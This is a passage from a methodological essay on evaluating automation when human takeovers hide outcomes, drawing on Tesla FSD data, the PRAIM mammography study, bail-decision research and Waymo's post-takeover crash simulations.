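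The E-value is also a minimum, reached only in an extreme case. With *a* and *b* both at 3.3, every manual mile and 30% of FSD miles would have to be in bad conditions. If the shares were a more believable 30% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles, bad conditions would have to multiply the collision rate by about 5.5.

The effect of road class, which Tesla did measure, helps in judging how much unrecorded conditions could matter. Local access roads are 2.6 times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles, and the manual collision rate on them is 4.7 times the rate on highways. By the formula, differences this large could have produced a false ratio of almost 2, but adjusting for road class changed the ratio by a factor of only 1.3. Unrecorded conditions would therefore have to distort the comparison considerably more than road class did to explain the difference in collision rates.

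The calculation so far favours Tesla, but it treats the unmeasured conditions as one factor, and Tesla lists four. Suppose that heavy traffic, bad weather, darkness and complicated scenes each occur in 40% of manual miles and 20% of FSD miles, independently of one another, and that each doubles the risk of a collision. None comes near 3.3 on its own, and each would lower the system's relative collision rate only to 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, but the four together would lower it to 0.54. A system that made no difference to safety would then look almost as good as FSD does after adjustment.

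Those percentages are invented, and the true ones may be much closer together. But VanderWeele and Mathur warn that a study probably can't produce a reasonable estimate if three or four important known confounders are left unmeasured. Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, criticises the push to make E-values routine, and asks how often an accepted association has turned out to come from a confounder nobody suspected. That question hardly arises for Tesla's data, because the company has already identified the likely confounders.

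It would be more useful to measure driving conditions in each mode. Goodall suggests sampling short segments of trips to learn the conditions in which people drive. A few thousand random segments from each mode, matched to weather records and the time of day, would show whether bad conditions are 1.2 times or four times as common in manual driving as in automated driving.

Another check would be to count collisions that the system can hardly influence, such as those in which another driver hits a Tesla that has been waiting at a red light. If these are also much rarer per mile with FSD on, even on the same class of road, then FSD is probably being used on easier miles. Such counts depend on where cars drive. Goodall mentions his earlier finding that test vehicles with automated driving were struck from behind at five times the normal rate, largely because they drove so much in cities.

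### Weighting for radiologists' choice to use AI

PRAIM, a German study of breast-cancer screening, shows what an evaluator can do when the data include the reason for delegation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites examined mammograms from 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, as the national programme requires. For each examination, each radiologist could choose between the usual software and a viewer with AI support.

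The AI tagged examinations as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If it rated an examination highly suspicious but the radiologist found nothing, it showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

During the study, the researchers learned that the "normal" tags influenced which viewer radiologists chose. Some radiologists could see the tags in the list of waiting examinations, read all the tagged ones in the AI viewer, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for suspicious images and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, against 53.3% in the control group,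 so there were fewer cancers to find among the women in the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They ran simulations to find a method that recovered the right answer despite this behaviour, then estimated the probability *e* that each examination would be read with AI, based on whether it had the "normal" tag and which radiologists read it. Because some radiologists nearly always used the AI viewer and others hardly ever did, weights of 1/*e* would have been extreme. They instead chose overlap weights, which are 1 − *e* for examinations in the AI group and *e* for those in the control group.

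If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. This gives the most influence to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and none to a pair who always used it. The method avoids huge weights, but the result describes the kinds of examination on which radiologists' practice varied, not all German screening.

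| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled per 1,000, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

In PRAIM, weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in cancer detection, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Easy cases had lowered the number of cancers found, which made AI look less helpful than it was. Adjusting Tesla's data made the automation look worse, because easy miles had lowered the collision count. Correcting for easy cases can therefore make a machine look better or worse.

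Weighting changed the recall rates even more. Without it, AI seemed to greatly increase the number of healthy women sent for further tests, but the weighted results showed no clear difference. The "normal" tags can't explain the apparent increase, since the AI group had more of them and should have had fewer recalls. Radiologists who recall more women probably also used AI more.

The remaining bias depends on whether the tag and the choice of radiologists capture every reason for using AI. Women's age, breast density and screening round don't seem to have mattered much, because also adjusting for them, and for whether a third radiologist supervised, left the gain at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of the combination reading each examination gave 19.0%. The randomised MASAI trial, which used AI in a different way, found a gain of about 20%.

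Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which the intervention should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They take this to mean that no confounding remained. But the interval around that estimate runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percent could have gone undetected. A bias of that size could account for a good part of the 17.6% gain, but not all of it.

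Because the tag has only two values, the comparison could be biased in a similar way to the one at the hospital whose staff gave the program the mildest hard scans. If radiologists opened untagged examinations, saw something worrying and switched to the usual software before submitting their reports, the most suspicious untagged examinations would end up in the control group. The weights would not correct for this, because they treat all untagged examinations read by the same radiologists as alike, so AI would look less effective than it is. A radiologist who saw the tag in the list and then switched software also counted as reading without AI, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. Some of the authors work for Vara, which sells the AI software, but both faults would lead them to understate its benefit.

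PRAIM is more convincing than the comparison of Tesla's fleet because the AI assessed every examination, including those in the control group, so the researchers could adjust for what had influenced the radiologists. A car's log contains no such assessment of the roads on which the driver left the system off. But PRAIM could count a cancer only after radiologists had recalled the woman and a biopsy had confirmed it. Weighting cannot correct for tumours that went unnoticed, because those women appear in the data as healthy.

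## Estimating outcomes that the handover left unobserved

PRAIM's data are missing the tumours that nobody noticed, and handover records usually have a larger gap. They don't show how the automation would have done on the cases a person took over, which are often the cases it would have handled worst.

### Selective labels

Selective labels are outcomes that are known only for cases on which an earlier decision went a certain way. In New York City, for example, a judge may have to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision is supposed to depend on whether he would come back to court, but the court finds out only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* to explain why data with selective labels are hard to evaluate.

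A handover also leaves outcomes unobserved, but what is missing varies by setting. A bail algorithm can score every defendant, so the evaluator lacks only how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A hospital's program could read the radiologist's scans afterwards, but if she called a scan clear and sent the patient home, there is no biopsy to check either reading against. After a driver takes over from a car's driving system, the evaluator knows neither the path the system would have steered nor what would have happened on it.

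Banks have this problem too, since they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) describe the common "known good-bad" shortcut of testing a credit model only on approved loans. They warn that this can be highly misleading, because the bank will use the model on everyone who applies. Quoting 1.49% as the error rate of the hospital's program is the same mistake.

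### Worst-case limits

The most cautious approach is to assume first that every missing result was good and then that every one was bad. In the 1,000-scan example, the program made 11.6 errors on the scans it kept, and the radiologist read the other 220. The program's error rate on all 1,000 scans would be 1.2% if it had read those 220 correctly and 23.2% if it had misread them all.

The range is 22 points wide because the program handed over 22% of the scans. Collecting more scans under the same rule would not narrow it. The radiologist's range is far wider, from 1.8% to 79.8%, because she didn't read 780 of the scans. The two ranges overlap, so without further assumptions we can't tell from the record whether the program or the radiologist reads scans better.

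Assumptions about the unseen scans narrow the program's range, some much more than others.

| Assumption about the 220 unseen scans | Program's all-case error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% to 23.2% |
| The program would do no better on them than on the scans it kept | 1.5% to 23.2% |
| It would also read at least half of them correctly | 1.5% to 12.2% |
| For easy and hard scans separately, its error rate would be one to two times its rate on kept scans | 4.8% to 8.4% |
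| For easy and hard scans separately, its error rate would be the same as on kept scans | 4.8% |

The last row is the assumption behind stratifying and weighting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) derives a range of possible answers when there is no restriction on how cases were selected, and a single answer under the assumptions that stratifying and weighting need. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives limits on the answer under various restrictions between these two extremes.

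The fourth row uses an intermediate assumption of this kind, which is often the most honest one to report. If the staff had given the program only the mildest hard scans, as in the earlier variation, its true error rate would be 6.6%, which is inside the fourth row's range but outside the fifth's. But the factor of two has to come from outside the record, perhaps from another hospital where the program read every scan, and a reader who doubts it should use a wider range.

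We can sometimes tell which of two programs is better even when the limits are wide. Suppose both programs later read the 220 scans whose true answers are unknown, and they agree on 215. On each of those, they are either both right or both wrong, so the 220 scans can change the difference between their error counts by at most 5. If the new program made 6 fewer errors on the other 780 scans, it makes fewer errors overall, whatever the truth about the 220. Liu and colleagues use similar reasoning for a harder problem, in which an algorithm has to be accurate and fair for two groups of people. When the known data show that an existing algorithm falls short, they can construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

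### Verification bias

In medicine, selective labels often arise because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill. This causes an error called verification bias. Suppose an AI program screens 1,000 patients and flags 200. Doctors test all 200 and find that 100 are ill. They also test 80 randomly chosen patients from the 800 it didn't flag and find that 4 are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy |
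|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged, tested | 4 | 76 |
| Unflagged, estimated for all 800 | 40 | 760 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Among the 280 tested patients, sensitivity is 100 out of 104, or 96%, and specificity is 76 out of 176, or 43%. Both figures are wrong because the doctors tested every flagged patient but only a tenth of the others. The data therefore omit most of the ill patients the program missed and most of the healthy patients it correctly left unflagged.

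The Begg–Greenes correction (1983) estimates the illness rate separately for flagged and unflagged patients, then uses those rates to recalculate sensitivity and specificity for all 1,000. Half of the flagged patients are ill. Of the unflagged patients in the random sample, 5% are ill, so about 40 of all 800 unflagged patients should be ill and 760 healthy. Sensitivity falls to 100 out of 140, or 71%, and specificity rises to 760 out of 860, or 88%.

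The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the 4 ill patients found in the sample of 80. With a sample this small, the true illness rate among unflagged patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 12%, which would put sensitivity anywhere from about 90% down to 50%. Testing more of the unflagged patients would narrow these ranges considerably.

A worse problem arises if doctors choose the 80 patients by their symptoms. They might then find 20 of the 40 ill patients instead of 4. An evaluator applying the correction would take the illness rate among all unflagged patients to be 25%, estimate 200 missed cases, and put sensitivity at 33%. The uncorrected figure would be 100 out of 120, or 83%, which is closer to the true 71%. If the record includes the symptoms, the evaluator can apply the correction separately to patients with and without them. If it doesn't, the corrected figure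 can be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

Selection of this kind can also cause a model to learn a false pattern. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training patients had all undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would get a stent or bypass. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days, which means they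 tended to give lower risk scores to patients who had an event than to patients who did not.

Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors who test a patient further after a normal ECG usually have another reason for concern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have hidden disease, and doctors test 90% of those 50, because of their symptoms, but only 10% of the other 950. Of the 140 patients they test, 45 (32%) are ill. Of the 860 they don't test, 5 (0.6%) are ill. A model trained on the tested patients would therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with high risk, even though the risk is low for untested patients with normal ECGs.

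The main result uses a substitute outcome for untested patients, since nobody knows which of them needed a stent. That could explain some of the fall in AUROC, but a poor substitute would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on specific diagnoses. Those trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.310. This pattern fits their explanation well. Good results on the recorded cases therefore don't guarantee that a program is better than guessing on the rest.

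### Contraction

In bail data, unlike the ECG data, many decision-makers see similar cases and decide them differently. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction that uses these differences to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 140 fail to return. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

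1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk.
3. Move the riskiest 100 from release to jail, so that 800 of the original 1,000 remain free, as with the stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those 800. If 60 of the 100 removed defendants had failed to return, 120 failures remain.
5. Compare this with the stricter judge's 140.

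At the same release rate, the algorithm has 20 fewer failures. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. If the lenient judge had received safer defendants, the comparison would unfairly favour the algorithm.

The method can't test a release rate above 90%, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done. It also tests the algorithm only in combination with that judge, who had already removed those 100. If she was unusually good at spotting dangerous people in the courtroom, the algorithm gets credit for her skill. The estimate is also imprecise if the lenient judge heard few cases.

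In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of comparison to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on 443,751 cases to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on another 110,938. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so the researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and sorted them into fifths by leniency.

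The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth, and their defendants had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. The second most lenient fifth could have reached its jailing rate by adding everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of its additional jailings came from that group. Kleinberg and colleagues also found evidence against the possibility that the most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out bad risks.

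Their best-known estimates are that an algorithm deciding every case could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more failures to appear. Because the algorithm would release some defendants whom the judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate those defendants' outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This is valid only if the judges had no other useful information. They report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known, so the gains may well be real, but their sizes are much less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

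They also tested whether judges benefit from seeing information missing from the records. They trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts, then used its predictions to choose whom to release. It did much better than the judges. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

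A judge might still have aims other than getting defendants back to court. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data using a framework by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for this. The framework tests whether judges' decisions could result from pursuing their own preferences with accurate predictions, based partly on facts missing from the data. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan found that the decisions of at least 32% of the city's judges could not. This is a more modest claim than a 25% reduction, but it is harder to attribute to judges having other aims.

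In handover, the lenient decision-maker is the person who leaves the most cases to the automation. Suppose a hospital assigns scans to two radiologists more or less at random, and one leaves 78% of her scans to the program while the other leaves 95%. Only 5% of the program's results are unobserved in the second radiologist's cases, so the worst-case range is 5 points wide instead of 22. This approach doesn't work with ordinary drivers, because they choose their own roads. Someone who hardly ever takes over may be very trusting or may drive mostly on empty motorways. A company that assigned its safety drivers to routes at random could use this approach.

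### Leniency as an instrument

Economists would call the assigned judge an instrument, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) consider earlier uses of judges' leniency, including contraction, largely heuristic. Their paper, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, uses instruments to work out what can be concluded from selectively labeled data.

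These methods need judges to differ in how often they release similar defendants, and to be assigned in a way that is unrelated to unrecorded risk. The judge must also affect the observed outcome only through the decision to release. This condition can fail in bail cases, because a judge who sets a higher bail amount gives the defendant a stronger reason to return. Meeting it would be a serious problem in PRAIM, where some radiologists used the AI viewer much more than others but probably also differed in how many cancers they found without it.

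If the evaluator also assumes that a defendant's hidden risk is unrelated to how much his release depends on which judge he gets, she can calculate an exact failure rate for all defendants, including those in jail. The calculation divides the difference in known failures between judges by the difference in releases. For the two judges above, using whole caseloads for simplicity, the rate is (180 − 140) / (900 − 800), or 40%.

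But a failure rate of 40% is impossible, because the lenient judge's record contains 180 failures and 100 unknown outcomes in 1,000 cases, so the rate must lie between 18% and 28%. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the stricter one did, 40% is the failure rate of the borderline defendants. Judges agree about the safest defendants and disagree about the riskier ones, which the formula's assumption rules out. Chen and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for most purposes and derive limits for when it fails. An evaluator who uses the exact formula should at least check its answer against the worst-case range.

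### Cases on which the experts agree

Methods that use disagreement between decision-makers don't work for cases on which they all agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If every judge jails them, even the most lenient judge's record can't show what they would have done if released. Weighting doesn't help either, because there are no released defendants to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to judge are often the ones whose outcomes are never observed.

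They propose using the agreement as evidence. Their method predicts how likely experts are to make the decision that reveals a case's outcome. Where that probability is below 5%, it treats the experts' judgement as the true outcome. It can then weight the remaining cases in the usual way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. When call workers decided to investigate, the data showed whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Otherwise the outcome was missing. Filling in the missing outcomes made little difference, because the workers were seldom predictable enough to fall below the 5% limit. In a partly artificial version with many confident and correct decisions not to investigate, a model trained only on known outcomes did poorly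 on the cases that workers had confidently dismissed. Testing the model on the known outcomes did not reveal this failure.

The method can make a model safer to use, but it can't show whether the model is better than the experts. It counts any disagreement with a unanimous panel as the model's error, even if the experts share a mistaken belief. If every radiologist in a hospital withholds scans of patients with metal implants from the model, their agreement shows that they distrust it on those scans, but not whether it would misread them.

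Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have regained consciousness with continued treatment, usually because doctors withdrew life support or another condition, such as organ failure, intervened. Without assumptions about these patients, the recovery rate can only be placed within a range 57 percentage points wide. Assuming that none of them would have recovered would be worse, because a model trained on that assumption would learn to predict when doctors give up. If doctors followed its predictions, they would withdraw treatment from similar patients, and the predictions would appear correct.

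Three to five experts therefore estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as opinions and report each model's results separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could differ substantially on the unknown ones. Bringing their own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts may have been wrong, or the two groups of patients may differ, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Reporting the groups separately at least lets readers see how much of a result depends on expert opinion.

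### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Sometimes a fixed rule routes every case, so there are no lenient and strict decision-makers to compare. Suppose the hospital's program reads every scan on which its confidence is at least 95% and defers the rest to the radiologist. A scan at 95.1% and one at 94.9% are probably about equally difficult, but the program reads the first and the radiologist reads the second. Comparing the program's results just above the threshold with the radiologist's just below it, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design, is therefore nearly a fair test for scans of that difficulty.

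The evaluator plots the error rate against the confidence score, fits one line to the scans the program read and another to those the radiologist read, and extends both to the threshold. If the error rate there is 5% on the program's line and 3% on the radiologist's, having her read a borderline scan lowers the chance of an error by 2 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues propose this design for evaluators who can't see the program's answers on deferred cases, as may happen in an external audit if the system's owner refuses to share them.

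The comparison helps set the threshold. If the radiologist does better on borderline scans, the hospital can reduce errors by sending her slightly more. At the threshold where the team makes the fewest errors, the difference should be close to zero, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the program and the radiologist are equally good overall. In artificial data that Palomba and colleagues generated, human answers lowered accuracy at the threshold by 36 points when the model kept 20% of cases, and raised it by about 48 points when the model kept 60%. When the model kept 40% to 50%, there was no significant difference, and the team as a whole was most accurate.

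On real datasets, most of their estimates were not statistically significant. This was partly because they ran so many tests that they used a very strict standard, but also because the method gives little weight to cases far from the threshold and so discards much of the information in the data. To reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 3% one, the hospital would need roughly 1,500 borderline scans on each side of the threshold, more than the whole example contains.

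The method also assumes that nothing except the reader changes abruptly at the threshold. If the hospital orders a second image for every scan below 95%, the radiologist's estimated effect will include the benefit of that image. An evaluator can look for a jump in patients' ages or in the kinds of scan at the threshold, and finding one would be a reason to reject the comparison. But some unrecorded feature could still jump even if the recorded ones don't, so the data can never confirm the assumption, as Palomba and colleagues acknowledge.

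Even a sound comparison applies only near the threshold. A calibrated program is wrong about 6% of the time when it is 94% confident, but about 40% of the time when it is 60% confident. Extending the borderline result to all 220 deferred scans could therefore greatly understate the program's error rate across all cases. The method can't be used for takeovers in cars, because no log records how close a driver came to leaving the system on.

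## Replaying cases and simulating what the automation would have done

A hospital can find out how its program would have read the radiologist's scans by running the program on them. Shadow running means running an automated system on a case without letting its output take effect. In the 1,000-scan example, the program would read all the scans, and the evaluator would find its 48 errors instead of the 11.6 on the scans it kept. This removes both allocation and interception, because the program answers every case and nobody corrects an answer before the evaluator counts it.

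The true state of each patient has to come from a source other than the radiologist or the program. If the hospital treats the radiologist's reading as the truth, every disagreement counts as the program's error, even on scans she misread. A biopsy or a year of follow-up is a better standard, as long as the hospital doesn't reserve it for flagged patients, which would bring back verification bias. The radiologist also mustn't see the program's answers, or her readings will change.

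Shadow running fails when treatment decides the outcome. In the study by Shen and colleagues, some cardiac-arrest patients had unknown outcomes. An evaluator could score a program's silent predictions for these patients only on their agreement with the experts' estimates, each of which was one of seven probability ranges.

### Why a recorded drive soon stops being valid

A car's software can also compute what it would do while a person drives, but the car's actions affect what happens next. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the software would brake at 3 metres per second squared where the driver keeps her speed. After one second, a car driven by the software would be 1.5 metres behind the real one. After four seconds, it would be 24 metres behind and moving at 8 metres per second. By then the cameras are recording from a place the software's car would not have reached.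 A lorry following the real car had no reason to slow down, so in the recording it may drive through the spot where the software's car would be.

Shadow running can therefore show that the software would have braked when the driver didn't, but not whether braking would have led to a crash. For that, the evaluator needs a simulation in which the car moves as the software directs and other people respond to it.

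### What Waymo simulated after takeovers

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used this kind of simulation on Waymo's test fleet in Phoenix, Arizona. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Reconstruct the scene. The simulator received the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data.
2. Let the software continue. They ran the version that had been in the car that day, since later versions had already benefited from lessons learned from these same takeovers.
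3. Model other people's reactions. They first left everyone else on their recorded paths. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, they replaced that person's path with the output of a model of human collision avoidance, which braked or swerved after a response time.
4. Classify the result. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

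The third step matters because recorded paths can produce false collisions. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulated car keeps slowing, the recorded car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

The opposite error, missing a contact that would have happened, is harder to catch. For example, a cyclist might wait at the kerb because the operator sped up, but would have set off if the car had kept slowing. In the replay the cyclist still waits, so the paths never overlap and the simulator never uses the reaction model. Waymo's procedure could therefore use human reactions to remove contacts, but would seldom use them to add any.

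The fleet drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars made real contact in 20 events, including one in which a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. In another 27 events, an operator took over and contact occurred only in simulation. For two of the 20 real contacts, the simulation predicted a worse impact than the one that happened, so Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated.

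| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some risk of injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the real contacts happened on the driverless miles, so the simulation raised the count on the supervised miles from 19 to 46, about 2.4 times as many. Waymo deserves credit for publishing the simulated contacts, which a plain crash count would have left out. Schwall and colleagues add that 6.1 million miles are too few to say much about severe crashes.

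The total depends heavily on the takeovers classed as harmless in simulation. More than 99.9% of disengagements, including routine ones, produced no simulated contact, so if 27 did, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. Without simulation, the interception range would have run from about 20 contacts to over 27,000. But if one disengagement in every 1,000 was wrongly classed as harmless, the simulation missed at least another 27 contacts, as many as it found.

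The reaction model also gave a single response to each situation. Suppose that in each of ten takeovers a typical driver would just have avoided the car, but three drivers in ten would have been too slow. A single-response model counts no crashes, although the expected number is three. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest assigning probabilities to outcomes. They also had to judge people's states of mind. In one case they assumed that a wrong-way driver was impaired and would not react, so in simulation he hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 mph. If he had been alert, he might have avoided it.

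These figures describe software from 2019. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so it can count real crashes. Companies whose cars still have supervisors don't have such a record, so they still need simulation.

### Simulators that learned from safe endings

Driving world models, a newer kind of simulator, learn from recordings how a scene is likely to develop and generate video of what a car's camera would have seen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each model received an image from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took. When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In many of the others, the simulated car left its prescribed path or the gap ahead stopped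 closing, and in one a van disappeared.

The paper attributes this to training data in which situations almost always end safely, partly because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. Interception can therefore distort the simulator as well as the crash record. An evaluator who relied on such a simulator would conclude that supervisors had prevented very little.

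The researchers' own model, trained on a mixture of crashes and routine driving, generated 86% of the collisions. It also generated false collisions in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same collection of dashcam videos, and in at most 1% of 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Even at a rate of 1%, false collisions can outnumber real ones when crashes are rare. If 10 of 10,000 takeovers would have ended in a crash, a simulator that generated 86% of real collisions and false ones in 1% of harmless cases would generate about 9 of the 10 crashes, plus about 100 that would never have happened.

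Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, identify a different fault, which is that world models usually receive the scene before a change of action and the new action, but not the recording of what happened next. Suppose a car pulls out of a side street just after the takeover, as happens in 5% of similar scenes. A model that sees only the earlier scene will omit the car in about 95% of its simulations. But the evaluator knows the car pulled out, and that may well be why the driver took over. Ignoring the later recording therefore makes the takeover look less necessary than it was.

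The remedy is to use the whole recording to work out what was in the scene, then change the car's action and predict again. A real drive can't be rerun with a different action to check the prediction, so Zhang and colleagues tested the method in an artificial world that could. Two world models failed to reproduce the reruns when given only the earlier scene, but both improved substantially when they were also given evidence from the later recording. The test covered only about the first second, before other drivers would have had time to react. Beyond that, the evaluator also needs a model of how other drivers react.

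### What an evaluator should ask for

The simulator must first be tested on events whose endings are known. The evaluator can cut the recording of a crash or near miss a few seconds before the critical moment, run the simulator from there and compare the endings. The set should include many near misses, because otherwise a simulator that turns every close call into a crash would score perfectly. Grading the results also helps. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades them by the smallest time to collision and counts anything up to half a second as a near-crash. With this measure, an error of a fifth of a second in a simulated gap is visible even if nobody crashes.

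*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes two ways to judge whether a simulation is credible. One compares its distributions of crashes, near misses, speeds and following distances with those of real traffic, and the other checks whether it reproduces the responses of real vehicles. Judging individual takeovers requires the second kind of evidence, because a simulator could match the real crash rate and still be wrong about which cars crash.

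The evaluator should also see results under several reaction models. In the merging scene that *CounterScene* (2026) reconstructs, a collision is avoided only because the other driver yields. Standard models can make drivers too cautious or not cautious enough. When *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated cars following a leader that braked, a common car-following model with its default settings produced no contacts, because it keeps very large gaps. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found the opposite problem in two programs that generate crash scenarios. Their vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches. If a simulation produces 10 crashes with attentive road users, 25 with average ones and 60 with distracted ones, the company should publish all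 three figures and its reasons for preferring one.

Schwall and colleagues all worked for Waymo, and their reaction models were proprietary, so readers could not check how many of the 29 simulated contacts depended on those models. An independent reviewer with access to the recordings and the models should repeat part of the work. The reviewer could also mix in events with known outcomes, without telling the company which ones they were.

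Finally, the company should simulate every takeover or a random sample. If its staff simulate only the takeovers that look relevant to safety, the result depends on their judgement of which ones were harmless, and the simulation is supposed to test that judgement. But a random sample has to be large. If reviewers checked 1,000 of Waymo's 27,000 or more cleared disengagements and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That would mean at least 80 missed contacts, about three times as many as the simulator found. Reviewers should therefore check more of the close calls, where a missed contact is most likely, and weight the results to allow for the extra sampling.

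### Fixed test routes

Fixed routes deal with allocation more directly, because the driver can't choose which stretches to give the system. Tesla tested FSD (Supervised) this way from June to November 2025 in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Trained drivers completed 611 runs, covering about 22,900 km. Tesla divided each route into tests, such as a roundabout or a traffic light. The system passed a test if it handled the situation safely and legally without the driver taking over, and failed if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic offence.

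| Type of test | Tests | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Avoiding a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

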